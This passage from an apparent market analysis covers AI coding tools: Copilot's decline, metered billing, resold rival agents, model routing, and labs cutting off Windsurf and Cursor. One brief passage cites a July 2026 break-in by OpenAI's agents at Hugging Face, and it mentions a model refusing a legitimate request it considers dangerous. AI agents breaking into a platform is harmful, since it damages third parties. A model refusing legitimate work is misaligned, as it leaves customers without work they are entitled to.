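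This comparison was observational, so its results depend on who used which tool and when. People may turn to an agent in weeks when they have many small changes to make, and the two tools may have attracted different engineers or different work. Microsoft's staff also have reasons to favour Microsoft's product. Even so, the result would be strange if Copilot had been far behind at the time, shortly before its share fell.

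By October 2026 Copilot was also close to the front on public tests. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) tested Fusion, a Copilot feature that chooses among Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for each task. On an index of three tests, Fusion scored two points below Claude Code running Opus 5.5 and cost $5.59 per task, compared with $11.42 for Claude Code. It was slightly ahead on terminal tasks and five points behind on FrontierCode. In November, GitHub extended Fusion to its website, its mobile app and Visual Studio (GitHub, 2026). All of this came after Copilot had lost its lead, so it doesn't explain the decline, though it may help Copilot recover.

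None of these tests measures how pleasant a tool is to use, how often it interrupts to ask permission, or how easily a developer can correct it halfway through a task. They also cover only models from late 2025 onward, so they can't show how far Copilot was behind Cursor in 2024.

### Old defaults and usage limits

Developers don't always use the best model that their tool offers. At the European software company Orosz described, the outdated default was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On *BC-Bench*, Copilot fixed 16.6% of bugs with GPT-4.1 and 60.8% with GPT-5.2-Codex. The benchmark's specialised language may exaggerate the gap, but even a smaller one would help explain why staff who kept the default found Copilot underwhelming.

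In this case Copilot's distribution worked against it, because some developers would have judged Copilot by a default model that was already out of date. Those who bought Claude Code were probably comparing that model with one of Anthropic's newest. Wang and colleagues found that 75% of Anthropic's large customers were using one of its two latest models, while many of OpenAI's kept earlier ones that "work well enough". A company that adopts AI early and then leaves its settings alone can end up with worse tools than one that starts a year later.

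Usage limits may matter as much as the model, though there is less evidence for their effect. An agent that can work for an hour is of little use to someone who uses up a monthly allowance in a week. JetBrains notes that Codex has historically offered higher quotas, and suggests that this attracted experienced agent users who wanted better value.

A subscription can cost much less than the same computing at list prices. A developer who gave Claude Code two tasks on each of 21 working days would use roughly $480 of computing a month at list prices, based on Artificial Analysis's figure of $11.42 per task. The team plan that Orosz's interviewees described cost about $150. Everyday tasks are cheaper than benchmark tasks run at the highest setting, and list prices exceed Anthropic's own costs, so the company wasn't necessarily losing money. But the principal engineer at the cloud infrastructure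 company believed that Claude Code and Codex were "definitely eating the costs right now", and expected to need $250 per developer for higher limits later.

If that is right, some of the apparent preference for a better product was really for a better deal. GitHub temporarily changed its individual plans in spring 2026, between the two JetBrains surveys that show Copilot's decline. There seems to be no public comparison of how much work each subscription allowed at the time, so the share of the eight-point loss that came from usage limits is unknown.

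### Where distribution still worked

Copilot kept its strongest position in large companies, where developers have the least freedom to compare tools. In The Pragmatic Engineer's 2025 survey, respondents mentioned more than one AI tool on average at companies of every size except those with over 10,000 employees. According to the newsletter, many of the largest companies probably allow only one. A developer at Amazon said the company banned ChatGPT and other outside tools, leaving Amazon's own assistant and a version of Claude that it hosts internally. Under rules like these, an approved tool can keep its users even if its rivals are better.

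Large companies evidently wanted Anthropic's models but were often content to get their coding tool from Microsoft. Wang and colleagues found in January 2026 that Anthropic led OpenAI and Google as a supplier of models for software development, which executives credited to its rapid improvement. In the same survey, Copilot was still the leading coding product.

Distribution also helped the tools that overtook Copilot. Codex had been available in the terminal since April 2025, but only 3% of developers used it at work the following January. OpenAI then launched a desktop app for it and promoted it inside ChatGPT, which 28% of developers were already using for programming at work. By mid-2026, 16% of developers used Codex at work. OpenAI's models improved over the same months, so promotion doesn't explain all of the growth, but a company without a popular chatbot would have struggled to raise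 developers' awareness of its tool from 27% to 65% so quickly.

Cursor fell from 18% to 12%, a larger proportional loss than Copilot's. That is hard to explain if the better product simply wins, because Cursor had released several important features before Copilot did, its users were fond of it, and its agents wrote as large a share of its users' code as Claude Code's agents did for theirs. The change of owner can't be the cause, since SpaceX didn't complete its purchase of Cursor until August.

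Orosz says many developers have moved from Copilot to Cursor and then to Claude Code. Early adopters were already considering alternatives to Cursor at the start of the year. *Skill Roulette* (2026) notes that Codex had reached 60% of Cursor's use among The Pragmatic Engineer's readers, though it hadn't appeared in the publication's previous survey. In JetBrains's broader January sample, Codex had only a sixth of Cursor's use, but it had overtaken Cursor there by the middle of the year. Cursor had no employer contracts on Microsoft's scale to slow its losses, and developers who had adopted it after a short trial could leave after a short trial of another tool.

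## How have platform owners changed their prices and opened their products to rivals?

GitHub stopped selling Copilot's agents at a flat price on June 1, 2026, and now charges customers for the computing they use. In February, it had begun letting customers run Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents inside its service. Usage-based pricing removed most of Copilot's price advantage among the heaviest users, who had become very expensive to serve. Offering rivals' agents lets GitHub earn money from them, but it also introduces them to GitHub's customers.

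### Why is a coding agent hard to give away?

Microsoft could give away a browser because another copy cost it almost nothing, but a coding agent costs its seller money whenever someone uses it. Sellers measure this use in tokens, which are short pieces of text. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. Cached input, which the model has recently processed and can reuse, costs much less than new input.

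An agent rereads the same text many times because the harness usually sends the model the conversation so far after each edit or command, so that it can choose the next step. If a 40-step session grows to 100,000 tokens of code, test results and replies, the model rereads about 50,000 tokens per step on average, or 2 million tokens for a single request from the developer.

The cost of a $19 Copilot Business seat therefore depends heavily on who uses it. Indiana Office of Technology's *Copilot AI Credits*, a guide for state agencies that use Copilot, puts a typical chat question at 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and a typical agent session at 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. A hypothetical light user asks 100 of these questions and runs four of these sessions a month. A hypothetical heavy user runs five of the 40-step sessions on each of 21 working days, and each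 session produces 30,000 output tokens.

| Monthly use | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 0.4 million | 10.5 million |
| Cached input tokens | None | 210 million |
| Output tokens | 0.14 million | 3.15 million |
| Cost with GPT-6 Luna | $0.11 | $4.99 |
| Cost with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.20 | $78.75 |
| Cost with Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.40 | $157.50 |
| Cost with Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.80 | $273.00 |

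*At GitHub's prices in late November 2026. The heavy user's new input includes the charge for storing it in the cache.*

With Opus 5.5, the heavy user costs $157.50, more than eight times the price of the seat. Output accounts for $63 of that, new input for $52.50 and rereading for $42. Without the lower price for cached text, rereading would cost $840. These figures use the prices GitHub charges. GitHub may pay the labs less, but even at half these prices the heavy user would cost four times as much as the seat.

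A flat fee can cover a few heavy users. If one developer in ten is a heavy user and the rest are light users, the average cost per developer with Opus 5.5 is $19.71, slightly more than the seat price. If two in ten are heavy users, the average rises to $35.02. Heavy users became more common once agents could work for hours, and a flat fee gave them little reason to choose a cheaper model.

### From a flat fee to metered credits

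When GitHub began selling Copilot to individuals in 2022, it charged $10 a month, mostly for code completions. In 2025 it introduced monthly allowances of "premium requests" for more expensive features. Requests to some models counted for more than others, but GitHub later acknowledged that a short question and an agent session lasting hours could still cost the customer the same amount. Customers who used up their allowance could continue with a cheaper model.

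By spring 2026 GitHub also limited how many tokens a person could use per session and per week. It had added the weekly limit because some customers ran several long tasks at once. On April 20 it tightened the limits for individuals, stopped accepting new subscribers to its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, and removed Anthropic's Opus models from Pro. GitHub explained that it had become common for "a handful of requests to incur costs that exceed the plan price". It acknowledged customers' frustration with the limits and offered refunds to people who cancelled.

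A week later GitHub announced it would charge by use from June 1. It said it had absorbed much of the rising inference cost and that the request system was "no longer sustainable". Customers now pay in AI credits worth 1 cent each, and the number of credits a task uses depends on the model and the number of tokens it processes. GitHub kept its plan prices the same and included some credits in each plan.

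| Plan | Monthly price | Included use |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | $200 |
| Business | $19 per user | $19, or $30 from June to August |
| Enterprise | $39 per user | $39, or $70 from June to August |

*The larger business allowances were a temporary offer to existing customers.*

The individual allowances TechSpot reports are more generous than the ones GitHub first announced. But for companies, the end of the temporary offer in September cut the use included in a Business seat by 37% without changing its price. Completions and suggestions for the next edit don't consume credits on any plan. Customers who run out of credits can no longer continue with a cheaper model for free, so they must pay more or stop. People with annual individual plans keep the request system until their plans expire.

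Many customers were angry. GitHub's discussion thread about the change received about 958 thumbs-down reactions and 24 thumbs-up, according to the website VibeCodeHQ. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* describes users who faced very large bills. A few customers defended GitHub. In the blog post *GitHub Copilot's metered billing*, a developer who expected to pay about €600 more a month still called the change good and said the old flat price was a subsidy.

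People with alarming bills are more likely to post about them, so these complaints are weak evidence about the typical customer. The light user in the example would have paid nothing extra. Business seats kept growing, and Microsoft reported in July that revenue from metered use was already significant. Growing use of Copilot had been holding down profit margins in Microsoft's cloud business, but margins improved over the quarter after the new pricing began. GitHub reopened individual sign-ups in mid-June, according to its *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

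While GitHub was tightening its limits that spring, Anthropic was wavering over whether Claude Code should require a $100 monthly plan (Willison, 2026, *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*). Inference costs were therefore a problem for standalone sellers as well as for Microsoft.

In October 2026 Microsoft said that GitHub customers' use of credits for agent features had more than doubled since metering began. Millward reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expects office customers to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly than developers did.

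Credit use can double without revenue doubling, because the price of a Business seat covers the first $19 of use. If a company's average use rose from $10 to $20 per seat, its bill would rise by only $1 per seat. If use doubled again to $40, the bill would rise by another $20 per seat. Some customers also paid more in September than in August for the same work, because the temporary allowances had ended. Microsoft's figure is good evidence that customers kept giving work to agents after they could see what it cost, but it doesn't show how much GitHub earned from that work.

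### What is left of the price advantage?

For a heavy user who works alone, Claude Code now has to be only a little better than Copilot to justify switching. When Copilot had a flat price of $19 a month, it was $131 cheaper than the Claude team plan, which one of Orosz's interviewees priced at about $150 in early 2026. Claude Code therefore had to be worth at least $131 a month more than Copilot, plus the cost of switching. With metering, the same user's Copilot bill is $157.50. If the Claude plan's limits allow the same amount of work, Claude Code is slightly cheaper and needs to be better only by enough to cover the cost of switching.

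Copilot is still a good deal for a company with mostly light users because its developers share their credits. Nine light users and one heavy user would use $197.10 of credits with Opus 5.5. Their ten seats include $190, so the company would pay $7.10 extra, for a total of $197.10. If it bought the Claude plan for the heavy user and kept Copilot for the rest, it would pay $321. If all ten were heavy users, Copilot would cost $1,575 and Claude $1,500. Copilot's price advantage therefore shrinks as more developers hand their work to agents.

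Indiana, however, limits each state agency to the credits that its own seats provide, so a small agency with several heavy users can't use credits that another agency leaves unused. According to GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing*, companies can also set budgets for individual users. With a strict limit of $19, the heavy user would run out of credits during the 13th session, on the third working day of the month.

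Such limits can make Copilot seem worse than it is. The Indiana Office of Technology decides which models agencies can use, and recommends steering developers towards cheaper ones. This makes sense for a public budget, since the office calculates that the same agent session costs about 100 times more with Claude Fable 5 than with GPT-6 Luna. But a developer who can use only a cheap model may conclude that Copilot itself is poor, as some developers did at the European company with the outdated default.

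Code review also uses the allowance. GitHub estimates a review costs about 25 cents on average at the lowest effort level, $1.50 at the middle level and $10 at the highest, plus paid Actions minutes. The $19 in a Business seat would cover 12 average reviews at the middle level, or only one at the highest. A company that used Copilot for both writing and reviewing code could therefore need far more credits than its seats include.

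Microsoft still makes Copilot easier to pay for through its prepaid plan for agent services. The plan has covered GitHub Copilot since February 2026, according to Licensing School's *Updates to the Agent Pre-Purchase Plan*, and customers have a year to spend the prepaid money.

Microsoft can also offer its own models. At GitHub's prices, the heavy user would cost about $10 a month with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a small Microsoft coding model, well below the $19 seat price. Microsoft doesn't have to pay another lab for the model, so it could afford to include a lot of use in the seat price. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna would cost even less in this example, so Microsoft isn't the only company with a low-cost model. The saving also isn't worth much if the model fails at tasks that Opus would complete.

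### Rival agents inside the platform

GitHub sells rivals' services through Copilot, which goes further than letting customers install a competitor's extension. It began offering Anthropic's Claude agent and OpenAI's Codex to some Copilot customers on February 4, 2026, and extended the offer to the Business and Pro plans on February 26. Customers don't need a separate subscription and can assign the same issue to Claude, Codex and Copilot to compare their work (GitHub, 2026).

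JetBrains lets developers use other companies' agents in its editors through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), an open standard that the editor maker Zed introduced in 2025. The editor starts the agent as a separate program, sends it the developer's request and displays its progress and proposed edits. Connecting five editors to five agents could require 25 separate pieces of software without a standard, but with ACP the makers of all ten products each add support once. JetBrains gets more agents for its editors with little work, and a new agent's maker can reach users of several editors without building an extension for each.

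Apple has added direct support for Claude and Codex to Xcode, its editor for iPhone and Mac software, according to Tessl. Apple makes most of its money from devices and services, so it benefits when an agent helps people write more iPhone apps, no matter who makes the agent. Opening their editors to outside agents is a harder decision for Microsoft and JetBrains because they sell competing coding assistants.

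#### How the arrangement works on GitHub

A company that uses Claude or Codex through GitHub is buying from GitHub, not from the lab.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who bills the customer? | GitHub, in AI credits and Actions minutes |
| Who pays for the model? | The customer, through GitHub's charge for tokens |
| Who controls the agent's identity? | GitHub, which adds an app for each agent to the customer's account |
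| Who controls its permissions? | The customer's administrators, using GitHub's policies |
| Who keeps the logs? | GitHub, which records the agent's actions in the customer's audit log |

During the first months, each session used one premium request, however long it lasted. Since June, GitHub has charged for these sessions by the token, as it does for Copilot's own agent. GitHub publishes what customers pay, but not how much of that goes to Anthropic or OpenAI.

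An administrator at a business customer has to enable each agent for the whole company and again for the organisation within it. GitHub also scans the code these agents write, looking for security faults, exposed passwords and unsafe dependencies, even if the customer hasn't bought its separate security product. The policies for agents on GitHub don't cover agents running locally in VS Code, which has separate settings.

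GitHub also controls the choice of models. In June 2026 it offered five Claude models with Anthropic's agent and three OpenAI models with Codex. A customer who wanted Anthropic's newest model on the day it came out might have to buy Claude Code directly. Cursor's users once got a new Claude model months before Copilot's users did.

### Does GitHub gain more than its rivals?

GitHub's best argument for admitting rival agents is that its customers could use them anyway. Developers can run Claude Code in a terminal, save its changes to GitHub and pay only Anthropic for the AI. Many were already using Claude Code at work when GitHub began offering Claude as an agent. Selling access to rival agents gives GitHub a share of spending that might otherwise go entirely to the labs. Tessl has a similar interpretation, that GitHub wants to keep agents on its platform as they become more common.

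GitHub's share could be worthwhile even if most of the money goes to the lab. One of the heavy user's sessions costs the customer $1.50 with Opus 5.5. If GitHub got a hypothetical 20% discount on the model, it would keep 30 cents. The same number of tokens on Microsoft's small coding model would bring in less than 10 cents, before the cost of running it. So GitHub might earn more by reselling Claude than by persuading a customer to use Microsoft's own model. It also gets paid for the Actions minutes whichever agent the customer chooses.

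As an investor, Microsoft also benefits from Anthropic's success. It recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in the quarter ending in June 2026, nearly twice Copilot's annual revenue, which is roughly estimated at $1.7 billion from seat numbers. The gain reflects Anthropic's value rather than its payments to Microsoft, and sales through GitHub can have contributed very little to it. Still, Microsoft loses less than an ordinary competitor would when a customer prefers Claude.

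The case that GitHub is giving its rivals free distribution is strongest in large companies, where getting a new tool approved is often the main obstacle. GitHub lets Anthropic and OpenAI get past that obstacle. An administrator can turn on Claude with a setting, and hundreds of developers can then compare it with Copilot on their own code. Such a trial could win users for Claude, as paid trials did for Bing, without Anthropic spending anything on marketing.

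But GitHub keeps the customer relationship and controls the bill, the permissions and the records. If developers want a Claude subscription for the terminal, their employer still has to sign a contract with Anthropic and review what the tool can do on an employee's computer. Some employers will decide that Claude on GitHub is good enough and never buy it directly. Anthropic loses a sale if such an employer would otherwise have gone through the approval process, and gains new income if it wouldn't have.

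GitHub probably gains more than it loses by offering rival agents to companies that control which tools their developers use. Individual developers can easily discover an agent on GitHub and then subscribe to it elsewhere, so the labs may gain more from them. The best test would be whether companies that enable Claude on GitHub later cancel Copilot seats at a higher rate than similar companies that don't. Either way, reselling agents leaves GitHub in a less valuable position than Copilot once had, because GitHub has to share revenue with a lab that also sells to the same customers.

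### Does automatic routing prevent lock-in?

Microsoft then let software choose the model. GitHub released Copilot Fusion to all customers on October 28 (GitHub, 2026). A developer sets the effort level to Standard, High or Max, and Fusion decides which models to use. *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* (Franzen, 2026) describes how Fusion can send a whole request to one model or coordinate several within a task. A cheap model might be enough to rename a variable throughout a project, while a difficult bug might need an expensive one.

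Nadella argues that this protects customers from lock-in, or dependence on a supplier they can't easily leave. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports his view that companies should keep an agent's harness, memory and context separate from its model. They could then replace the model without rebuilding everything else. In October, Nadella added that routers make models compete for every prompt and task.

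Nadella also argues that customers may need a second model because the first could become unavailable or refuse a legitimate request that its maker considers dangerous. His example was the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company repairing the damage from such an attack might find that its usual model won't help.

Microsoft itself relied on OpenAI's models for its office assistant until customers complained in 2025 that the assistant was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft executive, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, an idea he later said was "heresy" at the time. Microsoft now uses OpenAI's, Anthropic's and its own models. The assistant's customers could benefit from Anthropic's models without switching to another product.

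Nadella's argument is right about models. If OpenAI releases a better model, a company that uses only Claude Code has to change tools, or at least reconfigure one, to use it. A Copilot customer can get the new model through the same seat, with the same permissions and records. This choice of models also weakens the labs' bargaining power, since GitHub can send work elsewhere if one of them raises its prices.

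Routing doesn't make it easier to leave Copilot, though. Over time a company may store more of its agents' instructions, memory, permissions and budgets with GitHub, and a competing tool would have to replace them. Developers who no longer choose models may also lose track of which one they prefer, which makes a lab's own product less attractive to them. Microsoft profits from both effects, so it has a strong commercial reason to describe lock-in as a problem with models rather than platforms.

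The company that runs the router can also favour its own models. According to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call, Microsoft aims to nearly match each leading model three to six months after its release, while spending far less on training. If it succeeds, it could send more routine work to its own models and pay less to OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers might save money too, but they would need to know which model did each job to judge whether the results were worth the price. GitHub's code review selects the model automatically and doesn't disclose which one it used.

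GitHub bills each model Fusion uses at that model's standard rate, which makes Fusion easier for customers to check. *What GitHub Copilot Fusion means for your model choice* (Owen, 2026) points out that GitHub compared Fusion with Claude Code running Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, not with developers who choose their own models in Copilot. A developer who already uses cheap models for easy tasks would save less than that comparison suggests.

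The saving may also depend on a temporary 30% discount on Fusion's model costs for paid customers. If Artificial Analysis's figure of $5.59 per task included the discount, the cost would rise to about $7.99 when the offer ended, and the saving compared with Claude Code would fall from 51% to 30%. Microsoft says Fusion costs "up to" 77% less, which is the best case.

Fusion's performance also depends on access to the best models. GitHub buys many of these from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own agents compete with Copilot.

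## What happens to tools that depend on a competitor's model?

An independent tool that buys its models from Anthropic or OpenAI depends on companies that compete for its customers. A lab can sell its own agent for less than the tool pays for tokens, or stop supplying the tool. Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to its models in 2025, and OpenAI gave Cursor notice of a cutoff in 2026, each time because a rival lab was buying the tool. Both tools regained access after changing owners.

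### Why a lab might supply a competitor

Cursor grew by selling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through its own editor, and the labs earned money from every token its users consumed. According to Amplifying, Cursor reportedly once accounted for 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. The figure is second-hand and undated, but even half that share would have made the two companies dependent on each other. By February 2026 Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, so Anthropic had far less to lose from a dispute with Cursor.

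Toolmakers that want the best models have few suppliers to choose from. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of companies' spending on direct access to models, up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have popular coding agents of their own, therefore receive 86% of this spending. Open-source models account for 19% of use but only 4% of spending, so they are a cheap alternative that many companies already use for some of their work.

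A lab can profit from a good independent tool. If Cursor makes Claude more useful, developers use more tokens and Anthropic earns more, much as the owner of an indispensable part gains from better complements in Whinston's model. This gives the lab a reason to cooperate with the tool, though a weaker one if the tool can send the same work to another lab.

A lab's incentive to supply a tool weakens further if the tool might one day replace the lab's model, the danger in Carlton and Waldman's economic model of add-ons. Cursor started with an editor, used its income and knowledge of developers to train coding models, and then joined the company that makes Grok. A lab that had foreseen this could have had good reason to turn down Cursor's business.

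### When tokens cost more than the subscription

A margin squeeze occurs when a company sells an input to its competitors, also sells the finished product, and leaves too small a gap between the two prices for an equally efficient competitor to make a profit.

Suppose a lab sells a $100 monthly subscription with limits just high enough for a developer who runs five long agent sessions every working day. At the published price of Claude Opus 5.5, that developer's tokens cost $157.50 a month. An independent tool offers the same service and spends another $10 on servers and support. Labs don't publish what it costs to run their models, so the example assumes the cost is 40% of the published price.

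| Monthly amount for this developer | Independent tool | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription price | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Cost of the model | $157.50 | $63.00 |
| Other costs | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Profit or loss | −$67.50 | $27.00 |

The independent tool has to charge $167.50 a month to break even, so this developer would choose it only if it were worth at least $67.50 more than the lab's tool. The usual test for a squeeze is whether the lab's own coding business would lose money if it had to pay the published price for tokens, and here it would lose $67.50.

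A subscription also covers people who use little, so one expensive customer doesn't prove a squeeze. If a light user needs only $4.40 of tokens, the independent tool could sell the same $100 plan without a loss if at most about 56% of its subscribers were heavy users. Anyone alleging a squeeze would need to know how much the average subscriber uses, what the tool pays after discounts, and whether it could buy a comparable model elsewhere. The labs don't publish the first two. A subscription usually includes a chatbot too, and the squeeze will look worse if an investigator assigns less of the price to coding.

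Labs may also offer cheap subscriptions because they compete with each other, without intending to harm independent tools. Anthropic and OpenAI want the same developers, so each must consider the other's usage limits as well as its price. In the example, the lab makes $27 from a subscriber but would make $94.50 by selling the same tokens to the independent tool. It gives up $67.50 whenever its subscription takes a customer from that tool. The cheap subscription makes more sense if the customer would otherwise have gone to another lab.

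Published token prices have also fallen. At the rates in Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, the heavy user's month of work costs about $249 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $157.50 with the newer Opus 5.5, a drop of 37%. A lab that mainly wanted to drive out independent tools would be unlikely to cut their largest cost that much.

The law on margin squeezes differs between Europe and the United States. In 2003 the European Commission fined Deutsche Telekom for charging competitors so much for access to its telephone lines that they couldn't match its retail prices. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009, in a case brought by the internet provider linkLine, that a company with no duty to supply its rivals can squeeze them unless its retail price is unlawfully low. The maker of a coding tool would probably have a better chance of winning such a case in Europe, though it would first have to prove that the lab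 was dominant.

#### How Cursor passes on the cost

Cursor's older plans include some use of other companies' models. Its plans for new customers include only its own models. Individuals on these plans need at least the $30 plan to use Claude or GPT, and they pay for that use with prepaid credit. Cursor's *Available models* says this use is charged at published rates "with no markup", so Cursor makes no money on an individual's Claude tokens unless Anthropic gives it a discount.

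Businesses pay more because Cursor's team plans add 25 cents per million tokens for most rival models. The heavy user goes through about 224 million tokens a month, nearly all of them cached, so the fee is $56. With a $30 seat and $157.50 of Opus 5.5, the total is about $243. If Claude's team plan, which cost about $150 in early 2026, allows the same amount of work, a company pays an extra $93 a month to use Claude through Cursor.

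Other small sellers have made different choices. Zed, which makes a code editor and resells access to models, lists each lab's price beside its own, so customers can see any markup. Cline and OpenCode let developers pay the lab directly. A tool can't be squeezed on tokens it doesn't resell, but it then has to earn its money from something else.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf, like Cursor, built its editor from VS Code's source code. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. On June 3, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice.

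When Claude 4 launched in May, Windsurf's users could get the new models only with their own API keys, codes that charge the use to a customer's account with the lab. After the June cut, Windsurf bought what Claude capacity it could from other providers, removed the models from free accounts and offered Google's Gemini at a discount.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that week that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for lasting partnerships. A shortage would have forced Anthropic to limit somebody's access, but it evidently chose Windsurf because of the buyer. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a market research analysis, treats the case as proof that Anthropic will limit access when a competitor takes over a coding tool.

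OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through on July 11. According to news reports, one obstacle was that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI could have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google then hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their researchers, in a deal worth about $2.4 billion that also gave it a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Google didn't buy the company, so the product, the customers and most of the employees stayed with Windsurf.

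Three days later Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent, announced that it would buy what remained of Windsurf, including a business with $82 million in annual recurring revenue. Cognition said that Windsurf had full access to Anthropic's latest models again, about six weeks after Mohan had announced the cut. Devin competed with Claude Code, so competition between coding tools alone wasn't enough to make Anthropic refuse access. Ownership by OpenAI would have been different because OpenAI also made a competing model.

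### OpenAI gives Cursor notice

SpaceX needed developers to use its xAI division's models, which handled nearly 6 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter in late 2025 but only 0.6 trillion by April 2026. Developers already used Cursor, but it relied heavily on other companies' models. The two companies reached a tentative acquisition agreement in late April and a final one in June, when Fortune (2026) reported a price of $60 billion in SpaceX stock.

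Two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated August 28, proposed a shutoff on November 12, 76 days later, which was the most notice the contract allowed. The contract also gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had new responsibilities for its next model, Astra, as AI became more capable. It would keep existing models available until the shutoff but wouldn't give Cursor any future ones.

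The xAI violation was distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. IDC explains that Cursor could have produced a lot of useful training material, because its users ask models to write code, find bugs and operate tools all day. SpaceX owned both Cursor and Grok, so OpenAI had some reason to worry that its models' answers might be used to train Grok, though nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing them.

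OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Developers who wanted its models with a single bill and a well-designed agent would have had one fewer alternative to Codex. IDC expected the withdrawal to strengthen Codex even though OpenAI would lose Cursor's payments for tokens. OpenAI didn't cite this motive, and its stated concerns could still be sincere.

#### How much did Cursor stand to lose?

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's model traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. Truell had reason to play down the loss, and traffic is an imperfect measure of it. A company that used OpenAI's models for only a few difficult jobs might still leave Cursor if it lost access to them. But most of Cursor's work didn't depend on OpenAI.

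Developers could also get around the cut-off by adding their own OpenAI API key to Cursor or installing OpenAI's Codex extension in the editor. tbreak reports that Truell replied that the two companies' teams were talking, and referred to the trust people place in OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure". European customers couldn't expect much help from the law. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider, but not customers a provider drops.

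Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, citing a shortage of computing capacity, but it did the opposite with Cursor. Tom Brown, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's computing supply, called Cursor a trusted partner and promised more capacity for Claude in Cursor. IDC suspects that Anthropic's own need for SpaceX's computers influenced the decision. The shortage Anthropic cited earlier makes this plausible, but it is an inference from the two companies' interests.

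#### The cut-off that didn't happen

When the November 12 deadline arrived, OpenAI extended it. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" that week. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and the agreement adds stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their answers.

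Cursor's customers kept the models they already had but had to wait for new ones. In late November, the newest OpenAI model on Cursor's price list was GPT-5.6, while GitHub was already selling GPT-6 Luna to Copilot customers. A delay like this can hurt a coding tool even without a formal cut-off, because developers have switched tools before to get a newer model.

| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
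|---|---|---|
| Supplier that limited access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Lab buying the tool | OpenAI | SpaceX |
| Notice | Less than five days | 76 days |
| Existing models | Anthropic cut most direct access | OpenAI kept supplying them |
| New models | Windsurf's users needed their own keys for Claude 4 | Cursor had no GPT-6 models in late November |
| What ended the dispute | A sale to Cognition | New limits on the use of OpenAI's answers |

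The new protections support OpenAI's account of its motives. OpenAI gave up a contractual right that would have let it remove a competitor to Codex, which suggests that this wasn't its main goal. It may also have used the deadline to get better terms, which the companies haven't published. Neither case shows a lab cutting off a tool just because it sold well, so an independent company's greatest risk may come when it looks for a buyer. Its most likely buyers include other labs, and the possibility of losing Claude or GPT makes the company worth less to them.

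### Can a tool make its own model?

According to Amplifying, in January 2026 Cursor began trying to replace rivals' models with its own, partly in response to Claude Code. It already had coding models called Composer, which it built on open models from Moonshot, a Chinese lab. Cursor says more than 85% of Composer 2.5, released in May, is its own work.

Because Cursor started from an open model, it avoided the most expensive part of building one and could concentrate on how the model behaves in Cursor's harness. When the model used a tool incorrectly, Cursor's researchers gave it a hint about better options and trained it on the corrected result. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* also describes artificial exercises, such as removing a feature from a program and checking that the program still works. Cursor used 25 times as many of these exercises as it had for the previous version.

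Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It came first on CursorBench, which Cursor designed, when all models ran at default settings. Cursor also trained Composer to work in its product, so the independent results are a better guide to how Composer compares with the labs' models.

A third-place model could still be the best choice for many tasks because it costs much less. The table shows the heavy user's monthly bill at Cursor's listed prices, not counting any included use.

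| Model | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $249 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $158 |
| Grok 4.7 | $145 |
| Composer 2.5 | $55 |

*This assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens.*

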